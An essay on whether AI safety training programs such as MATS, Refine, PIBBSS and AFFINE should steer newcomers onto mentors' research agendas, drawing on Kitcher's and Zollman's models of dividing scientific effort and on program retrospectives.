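Many research skills are hard to write down. A newcomer who gets a surprising result has to decide whether she has discovered something or made a programming error, and whether to spend another week finding out. A mentor who knows the problem has probably seen similar results and can explain why he would follow one lead and drop another. If she brings a problem that is new to him, he can still criticize her code and her writing, but he has to guess at much of the rest. On this view, she will choose better questions of her own after watching an expert choose and abandon a few.

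The evidence on this question is indirect. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program. A 2026 MATS Research study of what AI safety employers need describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Research taste is the ability to find promising directions, choose projects of the right size and set priorities without constant guidance. Neither source compares trainees who work on a mentor's problem with trainees who work on their own problem. Trainees who always get their questions from a mentor may even get less practice at choosing them.

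Unfamiliar projects also take more of a mentor's limited time. Three fellows working on related problems can share code and check one another's work. If each has an unrelated idea, their mentor may have to accept fewer fellows, so giving one trainee more freedom can leave another without a place.

The boldest argument for apprenticeship is that the field already has enough ideas. In late 2025, Simon Lermen, a former MATS fellow, questioned the program's recruitment in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*. He suggested that understanding the problem mattered more than before because AI could now do much of the implementation. A commenter disagreed, writing that "most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can execute". The commenter thought the field had once needed people who could compare the main strategies for alignment, but now mostly needed people who could carry out technically difficult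 experiments. If so, newcomers who insist on their own ideas are probably passing up better ones that senior researchers don't have time to pursue.

One person replied that the field seems to lack ideas likely to solve alignment. Both could be right, since a mentor may have a long list of useful experiments that would not add up to a solution. Another person pointed out that senior researchers also had more ideas than time years ago, and that a surplus of ideas doesn't show that the current mix of projects is right. Mentors who share beliefs will tend to propose similar projects, and a hundred of those can still leave an important direction with nobody working on it.

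In winter 2023–24, when so many MATS fellows worked on interpretability, the same person had worried about this. They thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that work without the skills to judge how useful it was.

### What employers want

The 23 interviews behind the MATS study covered AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Employers in technical research mostly wanted "Iterators", who quickly run experiments and implement ideas on an established agenda. A member of the study team explained in a comment that most organizations have one founder with a new agenda, and everyone else works on it.

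That explains the demand, but it doesn't show what the field lacks. Employers have their own projects to staff, so they would ask for Iterators whether the field's mix of agendas was good or bad.

MATS Research itself thinks that training people to set new agendas may have a higher expected value for the field than training more people for existing ones. It doesn't say why, but one reason may be that most of the technical organizations interviewed expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. If they are right, newcomers who learn only to execute other people's ideas are training for the work that AI will take over first.

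Automation doesn't remove the need for practice, though. Interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept code without noticing flaws in its design. Research may work the same way, in which case a newcomer needs experience with experiments before she can direct an AI system that runs them.

The study reports impressions from interviews, and MATS had not formally checked the accuracy of the predictions in the study's 2024 predecessor. Employers said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision, so a successful apprenticeship is limited evidence that a trainee can work independently.

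### Why a field might divide its researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can analyze X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them. If only model-building can succeed, the chemists never find the structure, although each of them made a sensible choice. The group would have done better if a few had built models, even while believing that X-rays were more likely to work.

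Kitcher worked out how a group should divide itself. Let N be the number of researchers, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited effort, where p₁ is the larger. If n people work on the first method, they succeed with probability p₁(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where k is a measure of how quickly effort pays off. The second method follows the same rule. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods could not both succeed. The best number of people for the first method is then

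n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The group should split whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. With ten researchers and k = 0.3, for example, it should split unless the better method is more than about 20 times as likely to work as the other.

The answer can change if the first few people on a method achieve very little. In that case, Kitcher found that the whole group should stay together if the better method needs everyone to reach its full potential. If each method needs less than half the group, the group should split, but nobody may want to leave first because one person would achieve little alone on the other method. Kitcher's remedy was for a laboratory director to change methods and take the graduate students along.

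One argument for steering is that a mentor who brings ten newcomers onto a neglected agenda may give it the researchers it needs, even if none of them would have chosen it on their own.

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each method's chance of success, which he admitted was an idealization. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized the model. On a project page also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg describes an alternative in which researchers don't know at first how good each approach is and learn by exploring.

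### Ten researchers and two agendas

A small example shows how much the odds matter. Agenda A has a 60% chance of being workable, and agenda B has an independent 30% chance. On a workable agenda, n people solve the problem with probability n/(n + 2). Ten people on A therefore succeed with probability 0.6 × 10/12, or 50%. If three of them move to B, A's chance of success falls to 46.7% and B's is 18%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.533 × 0.82), or about 56%.

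| People on A | People on B | Success if B has a 30% chance | Success if B has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 54.2% | 49.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 56.3% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 55.1% | 44.9% |

When B has a 30% chance, the first person to move to B provides most of the benefit. A field may therefore need only a few people on each neglected agenda and can put most newcomers on established ones without losing much. When B has only a 5% chance, everyone should work on A.

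The gain also depends on how different the agendas are. The seven-three split succeeds about 65% of the time if B can work only when A fails, as Kitcher assumed, but 51% of the time if B can work only when A would work too. A second agenda that relies on the same assumptions as the first is therefore worth much less than you would expect from its own odds.

The calculation so far assumes that people on B are as productive as people on A, but the case for apprenticeship is that newcomers without a suitable mentor learn and achieve less. If B has a 30% chance and the three people on it have no mentor, the split still beats concentration as long as each of them gets at least about 18% as much done as a mentored person would. If B has a 15% chance, they need to get nearly half as much done. Good mentoring can therefore outweigh the benefit of variety only if it makes a large difference or the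 neglected agenda is unlikely to succeed.

Kitcher thought that ambition might spread researchers across methods without anyone directing them, because people on a crowded method have to share the credit. In this example, each of ten people on A has a 5% chance of getting the credit, while someone alone on B has a 10% chance, so an ambitious researcher would move to B. But a newcomer usually needs a mentor, a paper and a job long before she can compete for that kind of credit, and the established agenda is where she can get them.

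### Giving up on an approach too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a group can drop a good approach too soon. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his models and tests them further. In the simplest model, doctors know that an old drug works 50% of the time. A new drug works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she believes is better. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

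If every doctor sees all the results, an unlucky run can lead the whole group to give up the new drug. Once nobody uses it, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups in which each doctor hears from only two others learn more slowly but settle on the better drug more often. In 2010 Zollman concluded that a community benefits from a period of disagreement, which can come from limited contact or from stubborn beliefs. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) notes that a community also suffers when it is slow to agree on a successful theory.

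Something similar could happen to a research agenda that loses its last mentors. If trainees all take their mentors' word that the agenda is hopeless, nobody produces the results that might change the mentors' minds.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited contact helps only when the question is hard. With ten doctors, its advantage nearly disappears if the new drug works 51% of the time, and is gone at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, groups that share everything choose correctly 99.1% of the time, compared with 100% for groups with limited contact, but they need about 20 rounds rather than almost 2,000. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have researchers share all their results while some stubbornly keep testing the less promising option. Their criticism does not undermine Zollman's broader conclusion, because a period of disagreement was necessary in all the models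 they discussed. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging such a period.

AI safety resembles the hard cases in some respects, since the field is small and its evidence is often ambiguous. But unlike the doctors, who find out whether each patient recovered, safety researchers can't yet observe whether an agenda would keep a much more capable system safe, so they might disagree for years without learning which of them was right. The models support keeping several agendas going, but a program can't use them to work out how many trainees each one should get.

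Zollman's historical example is also in doubt. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers mainly on acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was the major cause. In the usual account, researchers had abandoned the bacterial explanation because Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people in a 1954 study and found no bacteria. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Researchers had apparently lost interest before Palmer published, so his study probably wasn't the reason. Radomski and colleagues add that when a mistaken result spreads widely, more people have a chance to correct it.

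An established agenda can produce real benefits for decades and still miss the most important fact about a problem, as ulcer research did. A young researcher who joined an ulcer specialist in 1950 would almost certainly have studied acid, surgery or stress, and would have missed the main cause. The work would still have been useful, because an operation that reduced stomach acid remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

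### Odds, time and changing direction

People who disagree about apprenticeship often disagree about how likely the existing agendas are to succeed. In the example with ten researchers, a 5% chance for B was too low to justify moving anyone when A had a 60% chance. If A has only a 20% chance, moving two people to B raises the group's chance from 16.7% to 18.1%. Nobody can measure these odds, but different estimates of them may explain why Adam Shimi, who thought none of the existing approaches was sufficient, wanted newcomers to try very different ones, while someone who sees plenty of good ideas that need people to work on them wants newcomers to carry them out.

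They may also disagree about how much time is left before AI systems become dangerous. Suppose the ten researchers might get a second period of work, with a fresh chance to solve any workable agenda. B again has a 30% chance.

| What the ten researchers do | Success after one period | Success after two periods |
|---|---|---|
| All stay on A | 50% | 58% |
| All start on A, and six move to B if A remains unsolved | 50% | 66% |
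| Seven work on A and three on B throughout | 56% | 68% |
| Seven work on A and three on B, but B needs the first period to get started | 47% | 65% |

If there is time for only one period and B is slow to start, everyone should work on A. With two periods, even a slow start on B is worthwhile. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can therefore reasonably prefer established agendas, while someone who expects it in twenty years has more reason to start new ones now.

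The table also shows why it matters whether trainees can change direction later. If everyone starts on A and six people move when it fails, the group does almost as well as if it had split from the beginning. If nobody moves, its chance of success is eight percentage points lower.

Research on changing topics suggests that moving sets people back. But even if that setback halves what the six people who move get done on B, the group in this example succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 58% if they stay. To move, they have to notice that A isn't working, which is difficult while it still brings them papers, funding and job offers.

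## What happened when a program asked newcomers for agendas of their own?

The ten imaginary researchers could move to agenda B because it already existed. In practice, someone has to come up with a new agenda first, and newcomers have no papers or job offers on an older one to protect. Adam Shimi asked newcomers to try to create their own agendas in Refine, a program he ran at Conjecture from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund.

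### How Refine worked

Shimi thought a new approach could help even if it failed. Writing for Conjecture, he explained that many important discoveries came from combining pieces of evidence from different approaches, rather than from one genius who saw the whole answer. He called failed approaches that others can build on "productive mistakes", and pointed to histories of electrolysis and atomic theory in chemistry. In the example with ten researchers, an agenda helped only if it solved the problem, so if Shimi is right, the example understates the value of variety. But a few well-chosen cases can't show how often a mistake is productive. Many failed approaches presumably taught nobody anything, and historians have less reason to write about them.

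Shimi modeled Refine on startup incubators, which help founders develop their own businesses. He looked first for resourceful people, then for unusual ideas, and finally for knowledge of the alignment problem. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. They received a stipend of about $3,000 a month plus travel and housing, and they didn't have to work on Conjecture's agendas.

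Before the program began, participants read posts by five established researchers with different views of the problem. They then spent a week on the history and philosophy of science and a week on how to gain reliable knowledge about alignment. For the remaining ten weeks, they proposed ideas and discussed the assumptions, strengths and limits of each with Shimi. If an idea led nowhere, the participant wrote it up and started another. Otherwise, the participant took up the questions the discussion had raised.

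Shimi's reply to a reader of his announcement shows what this criticism could be like. The reader suggested penalizing an AI system for using more computing power than it started with. Shimi asked how people could enforce the limit on a system much smarter than they are, and how they would calculate an amount of computing power small enough to be safe but large enough for the system to compete with unrestricted ones.

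Shimi was Refine's only mentor, and he described his role as a generalist's. He hoped that someone who could see merits and problems in almost any approach would pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist who needed people to work on their own agenda. Using a generalist also saved the specialists' time. But he still wanted their opinion at the end, and five established researchers, including John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. A really strange idea would therefore still have had to impress the kind of specialist that Refine had avoided using as a mentor.

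### None of five

Shimi published the result in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), a few weeks after the program ended. He had aimed to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", comparable to Wentworth, Hubinger or Vanessa Kosoy. By that standard, he scored Refine zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not ones radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

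Shimi was happy with much of the rest. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and had met many people in the field. All five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but some participants had already been working on alignment when they arrived, which weakens this as evidence of the program's effect. Shimi also received negative feedback, but he gave more weight to the praise because he considered people in the field generally negative.

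He blamed the result on three faults in the program:

- He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, an online community interested in careful reasoning and AI risk. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and he had little chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist.
- He had not selected strictly enough for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment work immediately, coping with the emotional and financial strain of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve on at least one.
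- He had not given participants a detailed understanding of the alignment problem early enough. He would now begin with exercises, a tour of existing research and an effort to find holes in people's models of the problem.

The first two remedies are hard to combine. A sociologist who has barely heard of AI alignment is unlikely to want to work on it immediately, let alone for an insecure income. The third remedy is in tension with Shimi's original argument that early teaching shapes how newcomers see the problem. Surveying many approaches might do less harm than months under one mentor, but participants could still absorb the assumptions those approaches share.

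Shimi also came to doubt the program's goal. He thought that training people to find new directions left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He said this could be reasonable if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own. But he led a team at Conjecture that studied why alignment is hard and how to approach it, and he considered that work more fundamental and more neglected than training. He also thought most other program organizers were better at training than he was. Conjecture planned no further cohorts.

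This argument is a reason for Shimi to stop, but not for an organizer who has no competing plan. It also shows that a generalist mentor faces much the same conflict as a specialist. Although Shimi had no agenda to staff with trainees, training them kept him from his own research.

### What the result says about steering

Refine asked newcomers for agendas of their own, which is much harder than avoiding steering. To avoid steering, a program only has to let trainees work on what they would have chosen anyway, even if it resembles existing research. A program could therefore miss Refine's goal without steering anyone. Shimi counted two people with ideas of their own and a third still developing an agenda, and he didn't describe anyone as having joined his own line of research.

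The score is also weak evidence about whether programs like Refine can produce new agendas. Even if such a program turned one trainee in five into the founder of a radically different agenda, which would be a remarkable success rate, about a third of five-person cohorts would contain no founder. A score of zero out of five is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%.

Refine also had no comparison group. If mentor-led programs produce a founder from one trainee in 20, a program that produces one from every five has four times the success rate. But a researcher would need about 75 trainees from each kind of program, or 15 cohorts of Refine's size, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The researcher would also have to wait several years and have someone who ran neither program judge which agendas were new.

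Three months is little time to form an agenda, and Shimi made his judgment while one participant was still trying to develop one. He may also have passed his own assumptions on to Refine's participants, since much of the program consisted of discussing two of his frameworks, Unbounded Atomic Optimization and Epistemological Vigilance, both of which concern why alignment is hard.

The result doesn't refute his claim that mentors' assumptions prevent new approaches, because Refine never removed those assumptions completely. It doesn't support the claim either, because the participants may have lacked time, the right traits or good enough ideas, and one cohort isn't enough to tell which.

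### What the participants did later

Tamsin Leake went on to found *Orthogonal*, a European nonprofit that pursues what it calls formal alignment. By May 2023, about seven months after Refine, Orthogonal had a two-part plan, which carado (2023) describes in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. The first part is to write a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI system pursued it. The second is to design a system that takes such a goal as input and acts on it. Orthogonal's best candidate for the goal was a proposal called QACI. Leake and Persson later worked out its mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

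QACI has its own problem, method and open questions, so it counts as an agenda. It is less clear that it is a radically different one, because Orthogonal presents its work as a kind of agent foundations, which MIRI and others had pursued for years. Shimi might therefore still have scored it as zero. He may even have had Leake in mind as one of the two people with ideas of their own, since he didn't say which participant was which.

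It is also unclear how much Refine contributed. By Shimi's account, two of the five participants had been deeply involved in the field before the program, and two more had thought a lot about alignment on their own. People with that background might have started an organization anyway. When they left, the participants said Refine had been more useful than their alternatives, but no one could know yet where their ideas would lead.

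Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's later work points to a different way new agendas start. In February 2025, he published a review of the previous year at Timaeus, which works on developmental interpretability under Jesse Hoogland. He also announced a conference for Iliad and a meeting on agent foundations that year. His entry in a database of computer science authors lists two papers he co-wrote in 2024 and 2025. One is about how language models represent beliefs internally, and the other argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a model.

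The developmental interpretability agenda appeared in 2023, after Refine had ended, and it attracted people from both kinds of program, since Hoogland had trained under a mentor at MATS. Counting trainees who each have their own agenda would miss this kind of success, because several people can build one agenda together. Shimi's standard was also strict in this respect. If five trainees had jointly developed one excellent new approach, it is unclear whether he should have counted that as one success or five.

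In 2026, Linda Linsefors helped teach other newcomers as a mentor at AFFINE, a month-long seminar on the theory of alignment. The Alignment Forum's *Refine* page lists early work by the other two participants. Paul Bricman wrote about tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones, and Chin Ze Shen wrote about treating AI safety like safety in other branches of engineering. A final judgment of Refine would have to consider what both did afterwards.

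Leake's case is enough to change the verdict on Refine under a more modest standard than Shimi's. At least one of the five went on to lead a separate line of research with its own name and organization, which is a good result for a three-month program if Refine helped cause it.

### Researchers from other disciplines

The PIBBSS Fellowship, which recruits researchers from other disciplines, doesn't ask them to invent an agenda. The first fellows, in 2022, prepared with a six-week reading group on AI risk. The organizers have reported on three cohorts in some detail.

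| Cohort | Size | Main results, according to the organizers | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 fellows, 14 mentors | At least 6–10 fellows made interesting progress on promising research | Written output during the program; people from the theoretical social sciences |
| 2023 | 18 fellows, 11 mentors | Better research output and more lasting commitment to work on AI risk | Research on social systems, compared with natural ones |
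| 2024 | 12 projects | More publishable results and more work on current AI systems | A balance between technical and theoretical research |

PIBBSS has hosted projects like the one the imaginary physicist had in mind when she applied to MATS, and they didn't require a mentor who already had an agenda on the same topic. Matthew Lutz, who had studied how army ants behave as a group, spent summer 2023 testing whether groups of language models can do things that a single, more powerful model can't. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, wrote about using liability for damages to make AI companies bear the risks they create.

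The program has also let some people work without a mentor. Nora and Dusan report in *Retrospective* that a handful of fellows did this in 2023. These fellows had to have a research direction that excited the organizers and to have shown that they could work independently. The organizers thought afterwards that the arrangement had worked well. By 2023, the typical fellow was finishing a PhD or had recently completed one. Some fellows with mentors were nearly as independent. One mentor said that their meetings were mostly the fellow explaining the past week's findings and the mentor encouraging him to continue.

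These fellows could work alone partly because they had already learned to do research. In 2022, fellows with little research experience had a harder time and needed more structure, and the organizers became less likely to accept applicants like them. A recent graduate may not manage her own question as well as a postdoctoral neuroscientist, so PIBBSS's results are weak evidence of what would happen if MATS gave the same freedom to its least experienced fellows.

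Even experienced outsiders often join existing agendas. In 2024, the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich worked on theory that developmental interpretability relies on, while Matthew Clarke, who had done biomedical research, studied a standard interpretability tool. Clarke found that the features the tool identifies inside a model tend to occur together, which challenged a basic assumption about the tool. An outsider can therefore improve an agenda by questioning part of it, which gives the field a new method or criticism but no new agenda. The organizers noticed that the 2024 cohort was less varied than they wanted and planned to restore the balance in 2025.

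PIBBSS has had more trouble with the social sciences. Shimi said for Conjecture that even PIBBSS, whose cohort was more diverse than his, had struggled with the fields furthest from alignment. The organizers agreed that in 2022 they had attracted too few people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and similar fields. Nora and Dusan acknowledge that a year later most projects still concerned natural or biological systems, although Weil's was an exception. They still thought the study of social systems could provide valuable lessons, but they had made more progress with neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and similar researchers. PIBBSS invites political theorists, linguists and scholars of media and the humanities to apply to its 2026 winter program.

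PIBBSS alumni have gone on to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Google and several universities, and some have founded safety organizations. But the published results mostly describe careers, research output and satisfaction, and don't show how many alumni started a distinct agenda. The organizers also made most of the judgments about progress themselves, without a comparison group of similar researchers. PIBBSS has shown that a program can bring unfamiliar expertise into AI safety, but not yet that the field tries more approaches as a result.

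### Newer programs

Some recent programs also give participants a choice of subject. *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, reports that each fellow did a research project of their choice with a supervisor. Some moved into completely new subjects, while others extended earlier work. Iliad scheduled its 2026 fellowship, which emphasizes individual research, for June to August, so it is too early to know what its fellows will do next.

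The 2026 seminar where Linsefors taught went further and required no research output. *AFFINE*, the organizers' retrospective, argues that most programs expect results within months, which pushes newcomers towards problems someone has already defined. The seminar instead gave 30 participants a month to think about the foundations of alignment. It had mentors, but participants learned mostly from one another. They used an app to mark the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them.

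At first, the participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, so they tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and deliver it. If that is typical, trainees without a mentor's agenda may still steer themselves towards whatever they think the host prefers. The organizers responded by saying openly that they wanted ambitious theoretical work and nothing empirical. That probably made the month less confusing, but it also ruled out a large part of the field, because participants could choose their own questions only within theoretical research.

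A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic when they left, but Shimi still gave that program a score of zero. AFFINE's organizers plan another seminar, possibly by the end of 2026, and a fellowship for longer-term thinking, which would give people more time to turn an idea into an agenda.

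## Which safeguards have mentor-led programs tried, and did they work?

Refine and PIBBSS loosened the tie between newcomers and existing agendas, but most fellows still train in programs that keep that tie. Organizers of those programs can only try to limit its side effects, and MATS has published the most about its attempts. Some are meant to keep individual fellows from adopting a mentor's assumptions along with the project. Others deal with the mix of mentors, because a program can also send too many people into one agenda.

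### Owning a project and changing mentors

In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS said it encouraged fellows to "own" their projects and not to defer unnecessarily to mentors or other experts. This advice applies just after a fellow has accepted a mentor's project. A fellow who treats the project as her own is more likely to notice a weak assumption and change the plan, even though she may not have chosen the question. But encouragement doesn't give her the power to change it. Mentors have the final say over which projects they offer, and in some streams the person who pitched a project remains its main decision-maker.

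A fellow who disagrees with the whole agenda may be able to leave it. MATS reported that several fellows had switched mentors during the program when their research interests diverged. This is some of the best evidence for its individual safeguards because it records what fellows did, not how they rated themselves. But MATS didn't say how many fellows had asked to switch, or how much their new agendas differed from their old ones. A fellow who moves from one interpretability mentor to another may still be working on much the same agenda.

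Switching mentors is also hard to arrange in ten weeks, because the new mentor needs time for another fellow. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a fifth of mentors said an extra fellow would have left them less time for their other fellows.

Some streams let fellows compare projects or mentors without formally switching. The Anthropic stream does this through a trial week. Another stream is at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. According to MATS's description of its summer 2026 program, most fellows there work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. They typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with others or learning about other people's research. This lets fellows compare several people's judgment, although those people all work towards the center's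 goals.

### Hearing from people outside the stream

MATS also tried to stop fellows from absorbing a single view of the problem. Fellows generally shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups. It invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn their mentor's view well enough to use it but still decide for themselves whether it is right.

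MATS expected mixing the streams to help because fellows spend far more time with one another than with their mentors. In a MATS survey of alumni, 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. But many of those peers may work in the same field. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 44% of the research was on interpretability, so an interpretability fellow with four randomly chosen housemates would have lived with nearly two others from that field, on average. And mixing can expose fellows only to agendas that the program has admitted.

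Discussion groups might have balanced mentors' influence, but they had to compete with research for fellows' time, and mentors could keep fellows away from them. In summer 2023, MATS offered four sessions of a general course on alignment before the main program. About a quarter of fellows attended none, and only about 15% attended all four. MATS thought this was probably because many mentors had assigned their own reading, and some had explicitly told fellows to give the course a low priority.

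Strategy discussions replaced the course the next winter. Many fellows also wanted fewer of these, so MATS decided to make them opt-in for future fellows. That respects fellows' time, but those who see no reason to question their mentor's view are probably among the least likely to sign up.

Fellows rated the winter's seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average in optional surveys. A 10 meant a seminar had significantly changed their research interests or priorities, and a 1 meant it was not worth attending. The number of tens would show how often a speaker changed a fellow's direction. The average is much less useful, because a fellow might give a 7 to a seminar that taught her a technique for her mentor's project. MATS had also cut the number of seminars with guest speakers from 23 the previous summer to 12.

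### Writing down the reason for a project

MATS has fellows write a research plan halfway through the program to make them examine their project's purpose. In winter 2023–24, graders gave up to 20 points for the threat model (an account of how AI could cause harm), 40 for explaining how the project would reduce that harm and 40 for the planned work. The median scores were 15, 32 and 32.

Most fellows could therefore give a reasonable justification for their work. But none of the three parts involves comparing it with other agendas. The physicist could score well by explaining how her mentor's project reduces a real danger, without asking whether her original idea would reduce it more.

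A former fellow who took part in summer 2023 and again in summer 2025 doubted that everyone had thought at all about the danger AI might pose to human survival. Most of the 2025 cohort were very concerned about it, but some seemed not particularly concerned. This impression came from conversations, and those fellows may have been thinking of a different danger. If the impression is right, some fellows can complete a program that requires a research plan while taking the purpose of their work largely on trust.

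### Help from someone other than the mentor

In winter 2022–23, MATS introduced support staff who advised fellows individually on research strategy and obstacles. It wanted to separate support from evaluation, so that fellows could get help with problems they wouldn't take to their mentors. For example, a fellow who thought her project was failing could discuss it with someone whose endorsement she didn't need.

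MATS weakened this separation within about a year. The original support staff typically met only with fellows and MATS's leaders, but the research managers who mostly replaced them in winter 2023–24 also worked with mentors. In a trial of the new role, a manager asked mentor Ethan Perez's fellows each week about their progress, their obstacles and any feedback for him, then sent him a report. MATS had said staff would pass on such information with the fellow's consent.

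Mentors found this very useful. One said the manager's meetings revealed small problems or dissatisfaction, which the mentor could then address at the next meeting with the fellow. This helps a fellow who wants more feedback but is afraid to ask, but it is less suited to one who has come to doubt the agenda, because she may not want her mentor to know yet.

Some fellows still felt able to speak freely. One said the main benefit of a research manager was having someone to "safely talk with" about dilemmas, and another valued a perspective that didn't come from the mentor. MATS mostly measured the managers' effect on productivity, and the median fellow reported getting 10% more done because of them. It did not report whether anyone had reconsidered an agenda after talking to a manager. MATS made the change so that projects would run better, and they apparently did, but the change also removed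 part of the original protection.

### What the self-ratings can show

The most general evidence for these safeguards comes from fellows' ratings of themselves. In winter 2023–24, their average rating for breadth (understanding of the main alignment agendas) rose by 1.93 points. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a 10 for breadth meant that a fellow could talk to a researcher from any major alignment organization and come across as fluent in that organization's agenda. The average rating for research taste rose by 1.35 points. MATS measured taste by asking how well fellows could independently revise a research direction, for example by noticing confusion or abandoning unproductive work.

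A fellow could improve on both scales without becoming more independent of her mentor. She might describe five rival agendas fluently and reject them all because her mentor does. She might also become good at choosing the next experiment without ever questioning the agenda it belongs to.

Mentors also rated their fellows halfway through, with averages of 6.9 for breadth and 7.2 for taste. They rated them only once, so the ratings can't show improvement. A mentor may also see good taste in a fellow who makes the choices the mentor would have made.

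A program may narrow what a fellow knows. In the summer 2023 MATS program, fellows' average rating of their own understanding of the main agendas rose by 1.75 points, but two fellows rated themselves a point lower at the end. MATS attributed the drop to how people rate themselves, but a former fellow thought it might be real, because MATS had led them to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely.

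### An open letter about method

Roman Leventov thought newcomers needed better training in how to judge research. In a 2023 open letter to the program, he argued that alignment researchers, especially independent ones, should be unusually good at the philosophy of science, the study of how scientists test theories and choose between them. He wrote that the field has no agreed framework, that its subject overlaps with ethics, and that independent researchers usually can't afford the repeated experiments AI companies use to correct some of their mistakes.

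According to Leventov, young researchers at universities mostly pick up good method from their advisers by "osmosis". How much they learn depends on the adviser, and a fellow has months rather than years to learn it. He found only two seminars from the previous cohort that touched on method or strategy: a debate about how much to invest in interpretability, and a session on technical writing. He asked for more seminars on the philosophy of science, research strategy and ethics. He later suggested inviting philosophers such as Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark to discuss what young safety researchers should understand about philosophy of science.

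If this worked, a fellow would be better able to recognize and test the assumptions she takes over from a mentor. People who commented on the letter raised several objections:

- One commenter pointed out that MATS also prepares people for organizations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic. Leventov agreed that someone who joins a team with a clear agenda has less need of the philosophy of science. That may be true of the job, but a team in which only the leader can judge the agenda has nobody to catch the leader's mistakes.
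- Leventov wanted interpretability experiments to test particular scientific theories. Another commenter replied that many fellows took their projects from Neel Nanda's list of open problems in order to build skills, much as students in older sciences spend years on toy problems.
- A third commenter thought he should have written to the mentors, since the organizers probably left research philosophy to them. MATS confirmed that mentors had the final say over their projects, mentoring style and training, while fellows could opt into its general curriculum. Extra seminars might therefore have reached mainly the people who were already interested.

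MATS replied that it had already run workshops on research strategy and was planning more, including some on originality. Leventov had specifically wanted talks on ethical naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts, so his proposal would have exposed fellows to his own assumptions as well as helping them question their mentors'. MATS declined to make ethical naturalism a regular part of the curriculum because the topic did not seem broadly useful to the cohort.

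He thought five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, would be about right given limited time and resources, so he was not asking for more agendas either. A fellow with excellent training in method might examine her mentor's agenda carefully and decide to stay. Her decision would not make the field more varied, but she would have a better reason for working on that agenda.

### The share of interpretability

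Better judgment helps a fellow little if the program offers few agendas. MATS warned that it was large enough to steer the field unintentionally, and it has tried to correct its mentor portfolio. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* described mechanistic interpretability as relatively over-represented and announced a shift towards evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable). For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44% of fellows' research to 35% and to raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%.

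| Cohort | Share of interpretability | What MATS counted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 20% (mechanistic only) | Final projects |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | Fellows' research |
| Winter 2023–24 | 52% (37% mechanistic) | Fellows' presentations |
| Summer 2024 | 35% | Planned research |
| Winter 2024–25 | 23% | Fellows, by their mentor's field |

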